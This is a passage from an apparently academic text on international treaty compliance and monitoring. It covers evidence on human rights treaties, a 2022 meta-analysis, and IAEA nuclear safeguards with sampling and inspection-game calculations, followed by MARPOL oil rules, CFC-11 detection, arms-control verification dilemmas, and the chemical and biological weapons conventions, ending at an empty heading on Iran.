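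How much this achieves depends on the country. People organise when they have something to gain and a reasonable chance of gaining it. In a long-established democracy they gain little, because most of the rights in a treaty already exist. Under a secure dictatorship they would gain a great deal but have little chance of success, because judges who fear dismissal won't rule against the government and organisers may end up in prison. Simmons found the clearest improvements in countries between the two, where democracy was partial or new.

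Some rights are also easier to enforce in court than others. Lupu argues that judges often can't enforce a ban on torture, even if they want to, because the police control the evidence. But when a government closes a newspaper, the newspaper can easily prove it.

### What human rights treaties have changed

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, examined 166 countries over several decades, using measures of genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties usually had better records than those that had not. After she controlled for other influences, however, ratification was often associated with worse practices than expected. She argued that governments win approval for ratifying and then face less pressure to change. Another possibility is that governments with bad records ratified because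 they had the most to gain from looking respectable.

In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, Lupu (2013) tried to account for selection. He inferred states' leanings from the many treaties they had or hadn't joined, much as researchers infer the political leanings of members of parliament from their votes. He then matched states that had joined a human rights treaty with states that were about as likely to join but had not. Women's rights improved in states that joined the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women. He found no significant improvement from the Convention against Torture or the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

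A general conclusion about "human rights treaties" would hide this difference. Lupu's method improves on comparing all members with all non-members, but a state's record of joining treaties is only a rough guide to what it intends to do at home. A government might join dozens of agreements on shipping and customs without intending to restrain its police.

Measurement is a separate problem. Most scores for torture and political killing come from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose staff have become better at finding abuses and now count more acts as abuse. A country whose conduct stays the same can therefore appear to get worse over time, including after it ratifies a treaty. Fariss built an index that adjusts for the stricter standards, and in work published in 2018 he found that ratification was associated with better practices rather than worse ones.

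The legal scholars Chilton and Posner warn that the data can also make human rights treaties look effective when they are not. They compare ratifications of the Convention against Torture with Fariss's index for 1950 to 2010. Ratifications accumulate over time, so if repression is already declining for other reasons, such as the end of military rule in a region, a regression can easily attribute the decline to the treaty. The evidence for an effect on women's rights is moderately good, but findings on torture still depend on which index a researcher uses and how the model handles trends.

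### The 2022 review of treaty research

Disputes like these concern one treaty or a few. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to evaluate treaties in general. They collected 224 quantitative studies and used meta-analysis to statistically combine the results of the 82 better ones, which supplied 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

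*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by team members Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Two of the largest benefits in the studies of social and civil liberties came from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, whose members had less child labour and easier migration. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty, including an increase in child labour.

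The team also compared the designs of treaties outside trade and finance. Penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion were associated with better results, but procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This looks like strong evidence for Downs's view that demanding agreements need enforcement, and against the managerial preference for dialogue and openness.

Two problems with the review make that conclusion less secure. Combining studies evens out their random errors but not a bias they share. If most of them compare states that chose to join with states that chose not to, the average will contain the same selection effect. Comparison is even harder when nearly every state joins. The evidence that the Convention on the Rights of the Child increased child labour is weak, because every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified it and researchers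 can compare little more than early joiners with late ones.

The studies also measure different things, from trade flows to health and repression. To put the results on one scale, the team converted each to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 2 percent with a standard error of 0.5, and a human rights treaty cuts torture by 20 percent with a standard error of 15. The trade treaty gets a Z of 4 and the human rights treaty a Z of about 1.3, even though its effect is larger. Governments record trade in detail and conceal torture, so some of the gap between the results for trade and human rights treaties may reflect the quality of the data.

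For the same reason, failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier answered that question with "Not really." The summary for policymakers is more careful and says that many treaties outside trade and finance may simply not have been studied rigorously. The positive finding on trade is better supported. More recent work on the World Trade Organization also finds that membership raises trade on average, though the amount differs between industries and between rich and poor partners.

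Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when studies date a treaty from its signature than when they date it from ratification or entry into force. They take this as evidence that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal behaviour. The history of Article VIII suggests another explanation. Governments may tend to sign soon after they have changed their policies, in which case the improvement would cluster around the signature even if the treaty contributed nothing.

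The findings on treaty design are hard to separate. Treaties negotiated through economic bodies such as the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. The effects also appeared to shrink as more countries took part in the negotiations. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large negotiations weaken the text until everyone can accept it. But economic bodies also mostly produce economic treaties, whose members benefit from one another's compliance, so the forum may matter less than the subject.

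The team planned these comparisons before seeing the results. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out comparisons of treaties by subject, enforcement, number of countries and type of study. However, it counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, alongside fines and legal penalties, whereas the published recommendation is about penalties such as sanctions and expulsion. The result may not hold under the protocol's broader definition.

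The small number of treaties with enforcement clauses is a more serious limitation. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties in the review had such clauses, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the remaining 28. The comparison of designs leaves out trade and finance, so by this count it compares two environmental treaties with 31 others on subjects as different as torture and shipping. Any other feature those two treaties shared, such as richer members or an easier problem to solve, would appear in the results as a benefit of enforcement.

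## How a state's conduct is checked

The repeated game described earlier took the chance of detecting a breach as given. In practice, governments learn what another state is doing from its own reports, from complaints by the people it harms, from inspectors, or from instruments such as satellites and air samplers. Each source misses something, and who monitors a state depends on whom a breach harms.

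### Who does the monitoring

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways the US Congress can monitor federal agencies. It can examine them routinely, like a police patrol, or wait for citizens and interest groups to raise a fire alarm. Fire alarms require less work from Congress because other people do most of the watching. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, Dai (2002) applies this idea to treaties and asks when states will pay for the equivalent of a patrol.

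How a state's conduct is checked depends partly on whether the victims of a breach can tell that it has happened and who is responsible. An exporter notices when a foreign customs office blocks its goods. Nobody feels the effect of a secret stock of plutonium, and a fishing crew whose catch has halved can't tell which fleet took the fish. It also depends on whether the victims' own governments want to protect them. Governments want protection from a rival's weapons, and they usually stand up for their exporters, but a government that tortures prisoners won't help those prisoners prove it. These two conditions give four arrangements for checking states.

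| | Victims can easily detect a breach | Victims cannot easily detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **Their governments want to protect them** | Victims detect it and their governments complain (world trade) | An international body monitors (nuclear material, IMF loans) |
| **Their governments do not** | Victims and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) monitor (human rights) | NGOs monitor (many environmental treaties) |

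Central monitoring therefore arises only when breaches are hard to see and governments badly want to know about them. Governments that lend through the IMF lose money if a borrower ignores the conditions of its loan, but they can't see how much credit its central bank is creating. Banks and state-owned firms inside the country might know, but the conditions hurt them, so they have no reason to report a lapse. The lenders rely on IMF staff, who visit the capital and go through the figures. Dai notes that funding monitoring is easiest when a few states care enough to bear the whole cost themselves, as large creditors and nuclear powers may.

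The World Trade Organization also reviews its members' trade policies periodically, but the reviews aren't meant to determine whether each policy is legal. Breaches mostly become known when a firm complains to its government and the government files a case. In human rights, the victims know what happened, but making it public is difficult. In 1987, two Nigerian lawyers founded an organisation whose staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons, and their report brought in international groups that could pursue the matter further.

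Dai uses the theory to warn against copying nuclear inspections into environmental treaties. A government that wants to protect its citizens from foreign pollution may also want to spare its own factories the cost of compliance, and so have mixed feelings about inspectors. The argument is persuasive, but the cases are brief illustrations chosen to cover many subjects, and they don't show how often the pattern holds. In *Information and International Agreements*, Raustiala (2010) reports what he calls preliminary results from a statistical test of related conjectures on nearly 200 treaties. The theory predicts which arrangement governments will support, which may not be the one that finds the most breaches.

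### What each source of information misses

A government that reports on itself can be late, vague or dishonest. In 1992, 164 states belonged to at least one of the main human rights treaties, and nearly all of them had a report overdue, according to figures from the UN secretary-general that Dai cites. The International Labour Organization, which sets standards for working conditions, had received more than 80 percent of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War. Workers' and employers' representatives sit on the committee that examines those reports, so a government knows that someone on the committee can contradict it. Groups without a seat can also challenge a government's account. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, too general. Before the second, in 1987, twelve Japanese NGOs obtained copies and published reports of their own.

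Complaints miss any breach whose victims don't know about it, are afraid to complain or are badly organised. A prisoner who speaks out may suffer further abuse. A firm that documents a foreign trade barrier pays for the evidence, while its competitors share the benefit if the barrier is removed. Its government may then decide that the case isn't worth a dispute with the other country. Formal trade complaints therefore cover only a small part of firms' grievances, and a country may face few complaints because its trading partners can't afford to bring them.

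Inspectors can establish facts that a government would rather hide, but only in places they know about and the host lets them enter. They also visit only on particular days and usually examine only part of a site. Satellites and air samplers need no permission and can cover places that inspectors would not think to visit. But they detect physical traces, so they may miss work done indoors, and they rarely reveal who ordered the work they do detect.

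The methods work best together. Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits a government to a specific claim that inspections or satellite images can disprove.

### Nuclear safeguards from declaration to report

The most developed system for checking states' conduct covers nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept "safeguards", a system of declarations, measurements and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes most of the steps.

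The state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. For each facility, it submits the layout, the expected flow of material and the methods of measurement. It must send preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA uses these details to choose where to measure, and inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description.

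Next comes accounting, which resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The agency divides facilities into areas and compares what should be in each with what operators and inspectors measure there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a store starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300, ships 280 and ends with a measured 514, then 6 kg is unaccounted for. The difference may be due to theft or measurement error. In a store of sealed cans, a discrepancy that large would be alarming. In a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year as liquid and powder, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kg, so accounting alone could not reveal a 6 kg loss.

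Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Once an inspector has measured and sealed a container, nobody needs to measure it again as long as the seal is intact. If a seal is broken or the recording has a gap, inspectors have to find out what, if anything, happened.

During an inspection, IAEA inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. The agency plans for several kinds of deception. A state might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, record more waste than a plant produced, or borrow material from another facility until the inspectors leave. Inspecting both facilities at the same time would expose the borrowing.

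Analysts at headquarters then evaluate the evidence for the country as a whole. They identify every plausible technical route by which it could obtain material for a weapon, without trying to judge whether it wants one, and check each route for signs of activity. The IAEA reports the results annually to its Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member governments. If inspectors find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the director general sends their report to the board, which can call on the state to remedy the violation and refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

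### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors cannot look for every missing gram, so the IAEA plans around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing and differs from the critical mass, which is the minimum needed to sustain a chain reaction. The agency also wants to detect a diversion in time for other states to react, so it sets timeliness goals, which are the longest acceptable delays between the removal of a significant quantity and its detection.

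| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal weapon components | Traditional timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in fresh fuel or other unirradiated compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
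| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that makes uranium usable in a weapon. The conversion times are for a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs. The last column gives the IAEA's long-standing default goals, but its plans for individual countries can set other periods.

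Under an earlier IAEA definition, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time a state needs to turn nuclear material into weapon components. Monthly inspections don't meet this standard for plutonium metal, which needs the least work. A state could remove 8 kg of the metal the day after an inspection and finish the components two or three weeks before the next one. Seals and cameras may give earlier warning, particularly if they transmit data remotely, but there is still little time to spare.

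### Opening twenty containers out of a hundred

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they take random samples. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers, that the state has emptied five and filled them with something else, and that inspectors open 20. They miss the fraud only if all five falsified containers are among the 80 they leave closed. The chance of that is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32,

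which leaves about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. To raise it to 95 percent, they would have to open 45. If the state had falsified only one container, opening 20 would find it just 20 percent of the time.

Inspectors use the significant quantity, which is 8 kg for plutonium, to work out how many falsified containers to expect. If each container holds 2 kg, a state that wants 8 kg must empty at least four, and a random sample of 20 out of 100 containers has about a 60 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the state instead takes half the contents of eight containers, the chance rises to 84 percent, but a quick test for the presence of plutonium would miss the change because some plutonium remains. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many containers with precise measurements on a few.

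Three visits, each with a fresh random sample, would raise the chance of detection from 68 percent to about 97 percent, provided that the falsified containers stayed where they were. But the third visit would come too late if the state had completed its weapon after the first.

All these figures hold only if the 100 containers are the only ones. Sampling cannot find a container in a building the inspectors don't know about.

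### Material that a state never declared

Until the early 1990s, safeguards focused on material that states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared sites passed inspection. Iraq's declarations had been largely correct but incomplete. In 1997, the IAEA adopted a model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states may sign to help the agency check that their declarations are complete.

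The protocol obliges a state to report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. A secret programme needs many of the same things, so gaps and oddities in these reports can be signs of one. Inspectors can also visit more kinds of places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They can swab surfaces and send the samples to a laboratory, where tiny particles may show that someone has enriched uranium or separated plutonium.

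For a state without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For a state with one, it can reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The IAEA bases this conclusion on finding no signs of diversion or of undeclared material and activities, so it is a judgement about the available evidence and could be wrong. Other governments may share intelligence that would change it, though they have reasons to withhold some.

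In a statement from about 2021, the IAEA counted 136 states with the protocol in force, more than two-thirds of the states with safeguards agreements. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion about a state, it can inspect some declared facilities there less often, since a state that diverted spent fuel would also need a hidden plant to process it. Hiroshima for Peace counted 69 non-nuclear-weapon states under this lighter system at the end of 2021. Some states also accept checks by their neighbours. The European Union has its own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom, and Argentina and Brazil inspect each other through a joint agency.

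### How often to inspect

Inspections cost money, and an agency that expected to find no violations would prefer to spend it elsewhere. A state would prefer to violate its obligations only when it won't be inspected. A simple inspection game shows how these incentives affect what each side does.

Suppose that a state gets nothing extra by complying. By violating it gains *g* if no inspection takes place, and pays a penalty *f* if one does, because for now every inspection finds the violation. (Earlier, *f* stood for the rate of false alarms.) If the chance of an inspection is *i*, a violation is worth

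(1 − *i*)*g* − *if*

on average. This equals zero when *i* = *g* / (*g* + *f*), and at that rate the state is indifferent between complying and violating. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the rate is 25 percent.

The inspector's choice depends on the cost of an inspection, *m*, and the harm done by an uninspected violation, *h*. If the state violates with probability *v*, not inspecting does an average harm of *vh*. The inspector is indifferent when this equals the cost of inspecting, so *v* = *m* / *h*. If an inspection costs 2 units and an uninspected violation does 20 units of harm, that violation rate is 10 percent.

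The penalty does not appear in that second formula. Suppose governments raise it from 30 to 90. If inspectors still came 25 percent of the time, the state would always comply. Inspectors would then find nothing and start inspecting less to save money, until violating became worthwhile again. The only stable outcome has inspections at 10 percent and violations still at 10 percent, so the heavier penalty makes enforcement cheaper but does not improve conduct.

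This result depends on the inspector deciding each time whether a visit is worthwhile. An inspector who announces a fixed inspection rate in advance, and is certain to keep to it, does much better. If the rate is slightly above 25 percent, say 26, a state facing the original penalty of 30 will always comply. The inspector then spends an average of 0.52 per period, compared with an expected loss of 2 without the announcement. A heavier penalty now helps, because it lowers the inspection rate needed for full compliance. The inspector should announce only the rate, because a state that knew the dates could violate on other days.

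The policy is hard to keep to once it works, because after years of clean inspections a finance ministry will see cutting them as an obvious way to save money. Fixed rules make the commitment more believable. The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria, for example, specified how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of facility. In its statement from about 2021, the IAEA complained that funding for safeguards had not kept up with demand, and that sort of pressure would make a promised inspection rate harder to maintain.

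Two changes make the game more realistic. If an inspection finds only 68 percent of violations, as in the sampling example, inspectors must visit about 37 percent of the time instead of 25 percent. If governments are unlikely to act on a finding, *f* is close to zero and the required inspection rate approaches 100 percent.

### A rule that inspectors can check in port

The wording of a rule can make compliance easy or nearly impossible to check. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains why one of the two main rules on oil pollution from tankers was much easier to check than the other.

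After delivering its cargo, an oil tanker used to fill some of its tanks with seawater for stability and wash out others. About 0.4 percent of the cargo clung to the tanks, some 400 tons on an average ship, and the crew pumped the mixture of oil and water into the sea before reaching port. MARPOL, an international convention, set three limits on these discharges. Within 50 miles of the coast, a discharge was not allowed to leave a visible trace. Farther out, a ship could release at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it could release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, or less than 7 tons for a ship of 100,000 tons.

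To enforce the first two limits, a navy or coastguard had to catch a ship breaking them on the open sea. Even then, only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute a breach of the 60-litre rule. The third limit was easier to check in theory, because a tanker that arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue. But an oil-exporting country had to carry out the inspection, and it might be reluctant to trouble its customers' ships.

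MARPOL also required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks and equipment for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Anyone supervising a ship's construction, or an inspector in any port, could see whether it had them. A captain could break a discharge limit on every voyage, but breaking this rule required an owner to build or run a ship without them.

In *Regime design matters* (1994), Mitchell found much higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period and gave strong economic reasons to cheat, so he attributes the difference to their design. His case is stronger because owners complied better with the more expensive rule. Separate tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, while careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 a voyage in oil.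 Oil companies and most shipping states had also opposed the equipment rule, preferring the discharge limits. However, the ports' power to detain ships explains some of the difference in compliance.

The equipment rule also has a weakness, because having the required tanks doesn't guarantee that a ship will keep oil out of the sea. The National Academies' *Oil in the Sea III* (2003) notes that crews may still put ballast in cargo tanks when severe weather threatens the ship. Discharges in general remain hard to police. The Guardian and Watershed Investigations compared incident reports with a satellite study and found that authorities had received reports of only 474 of more than 90,000 oil slicks from ships between 2014 and 2019. That count covers ships of every kind, so it doesn't measure tankers' compliance, but it shows that authorities hear about few slicks when nobody is required to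 look for them.

### Catching a banned gas in the air

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required all members to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported production close to zero from 2006 on. No inspectors visit factories to confirm those figures.

Scientists could nevertheless check the total. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys CFC-11 slowly and at a roughly known rate, so that

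emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

The concentration was falling, as expected, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast as before. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or roughly 25 percent. Old foam and refrigerators leak the gas for decades, but that could not easily explain a sudden increase, so the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

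A worldwide average could not show where the gas came from, so a 2019 study by Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which record short peaks when the wind brings polluted air. They traced the winds backwards in computer models and estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. The increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, an NGO, had reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces admitted using the gas in foam.

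Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues found that the world emitted about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 less than in 2018 and close to the average for 2008–2012. For eastern China, Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 below the 2014–2017 level.

Exposure probably contributed to the fall in CFC-11 emissions, since Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers after the first findings. But Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals dropped one to two years earlier. This suggests that production was already declining in 2017–2018, and some of the decline may have come before the findings were public.

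The case fits Dai's scheme only partly. Under the scheme, monitoring would fall to NGOs, because nobody feels the loss of a little ozone or can tell who caused it. An NGO did find the factories, but scientists raised the alarm, using measurements that governments had funded for decades, largely for research. Their evidence took about five years to appear, and it pointed to a region but did not show which companies were responsible or what officials knew. The monitoring stations covered only some industrial areas, so the source of the remaining increase is still uncertain.

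## Why states refuse inspection and withhold evidence

An inspector who confirms that a military base holds no banned missiles will also see its radar, guards and state of repair. An honest government may therefore want to keep inspectors out, and other governments can't easily tell it from one that is cheating. A government that has evidence of another state's breach may also withhold it, because showing the evidence may reveal how its spies obtained it.

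### Enough access, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse to give inspectors unrestricted access because it would also help an attacker. They use this to explain why rivals keep paying for arms races when both would save money by agreeing to limits. Fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

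In their model, one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet a transparency requirement, which is that monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter secret arming. It also has to meet a security requirement, which is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

Some invented numbers show how the two requirements interact. Suppose that the states are dividing something worth 1 unit per period, or 10 units in total with a discount factor δ of 0.9. A war would leave the monitoring state with 6.5 units and the other with 3, and destroy the remaining 0.5. With new weapons, the second state could get 8. In each period it can spend *k* = 0.1 on a secret programme, which succeeds with probability λ. An agreement can deter it if

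δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*,

where τ is the chance of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, *S* is what the agreement saves (0.5) and *G* is what the weapons would add to the second state's position (8 − 3 = 5). The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the monitoring state can offer, multiplied by the chance that cheating comes to light. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. If λ is 5 percent, monitors need to detect the programme 24 percent of the time. If λ is 10 percent, they need to detect it 75 percent of the time, so weapons that a state can build quickly require much closer monitoring.

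The security requirement limits how much access inspectors can have. When λ is 10 percent, the second state will shut out the inspectors and arm openly unless the agreement offers it at least 3.05, the value of doing so. The states also share 1 unit before either can break the agreement, which leaves 10 − 1 − 3.05 = 5.95 for the monitoring state. Because the monitoring state can attack in the next period, the agreement holds only if an attack at that point is worth no more than 5.95 / 0.9 ≈ 6.6. A war without inspections is already worth 6.5, so even a small leak of military information would break the agreement.

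In Coe and Vaynman's model, states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat. Because inspections usually reveal more, they predict agreements without inspections where satellites and spies can provide enough information, agreements with inspections where close access exposes few other secrets, and no agreement elsewhere. A ban on producing nuclear material is relatively easy to monitor because there are few plants, and they are large and slow. A ban on assembling the material into bombs would be much harder to monitor, since a state could do that at many military bases and pass it off as work on conventional explosives.

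### Palaces, warships and mobile missiles

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, and the United States took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. But the United States was also helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would have exposed his security arrangements. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected him personally. Nearly all the obstructed visits involved sites connected to his security, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

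The recordings are good evidence of what Iraq's leaders feared. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This claim is less certain, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied by inspections that found no banned weapons.

Inspections can expose weakness as well as strength. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. Governments did limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. But spies could not reliably detect small excesses in tonnage, which helps explain the oversized cruisers described earlier.

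Better inspection methods can sometimes overcome states' objections. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites. American officials then realised they didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. In the second round of talks, they proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals' objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military power. These changes cleared the way for the 1987 treaty.

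Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three sets of cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows that the cases are important, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Archives can show that officials worried about secrets, but it is harder to establish that this worry mattered more than opposition at home or a desire for military superiority.

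### When civilian and military uses look alike

*Dual Use Deception*, by Vaynman and Volpe, examines how technology affects this trade-off. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, yet states have agreed on limits for rockets, warships and nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the prospects for agreement depend on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread.

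Military uranium enrichment is hard to distinguish from civilian enrichment because the same centrifuges can produce bomb material or reactor fuel. But the centrifuges sit in a few specialised plants, so inspectors can examine them without visiting the rest of a country's industry. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, because inspectors would need close access to much of the economy and the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe classified modern weapons technologies by these two features and found that the record of agreements largely fits this theory. The classifications require judgement, though, and a technology can spread or become harder to distinguish after governments have negotiated a treaty.

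Governments could make cheating easier to spot by banning the civilian version of a military technology too. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to decide whether a truck was military. No government would have agreed to give up civilian vehicles for that purpose.

### Evidence that a government cannot show

Intelligence agencies sometimes discover a breach that inspectors have missed. If their government publishes an intercepted call or a detailed satellite photograph, the violator may change its codes, move the work underground or arrest the informant. If it makes the accusation without evidence, other states may not believe it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) call this the "disclosure dilemma". In earlier work, they argue that governments also stay silent for fear that publicity about cheating will convince other states that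 everyone cheats.

An international body can help if it can keep secrets. A government gives it intelligence in confidence, and the body compares this with its own records and asks the suspected state for an explanation or a visit. If inspectors then find traces of nuclear material, they can report their own samples without mentioning the original source. After failing to detect Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, the IAEA began to use members' intelligence more and strengthened its protection of confidential information.

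Carnegie and Carson collected data on intelligence that governments gave to the IAEA and analysed known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their theory predicts the increase in sharing more directly than the fall in facilities, which is harder to attribute to confidentiality because the Cold War had ended and the IAEA was gaining wider inspection powers in the same decade.

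Relying on states for intelligence gives influence to countries with large intelligence services, which can choose to report on rivals but not allies. Their information may also be wrong. In March 2003, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. An independent body can catch such errors, but a state that sees it receiving secrets from an enemy may suspect it of passing information back.

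### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member state. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. Within 12 hours, a three-quarters majority of its 41-member executive council can block a request it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. Otherwise the suspected state has to let the inspectors in.

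The convention lets the host protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present, or limit inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove compliance another way. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. This gives the host about five days to hide documents or move equipment, although chemical residues are harder to remove.

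No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and the fifth review conference in 2023, even though governments accused one another of violations. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury in 2018, Britain accused Russia but asked the OPCW only to identify the nerve agent from samples taken in England. A challenge inspection would have required Britain to name a suspicious site in Russia. Naming a site can expose intelligence, and an inspection that finds nothing lets the suspect claim innocence. The suspect may also retaliate with its own request. The threat of inspection might still have deterred some violations, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it did.

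### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not set up a body to inspect members. A member that suspects a breach can consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union, one of those five, joined the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and officially made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. Meselson and colleagues (1994) later mapped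 where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments mostly pressed Moscow in private, partly to protect sources and partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev. Russia acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States. The visits covered civilian sites, but the three governments never agreed on access to military ones, and the exchange collapsed.

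From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities, allow visits to some of them and accept investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not expose a determined cheat but would put biodefence and drug-industry secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft offered both too little transparency and too little security. Supporters replied that inspections could deter cheating even if they did not guarantee detection. Biology is an especially difficult case in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and hospitals, universities and companies all use similar equipment.

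### What inspectors lost in Iran

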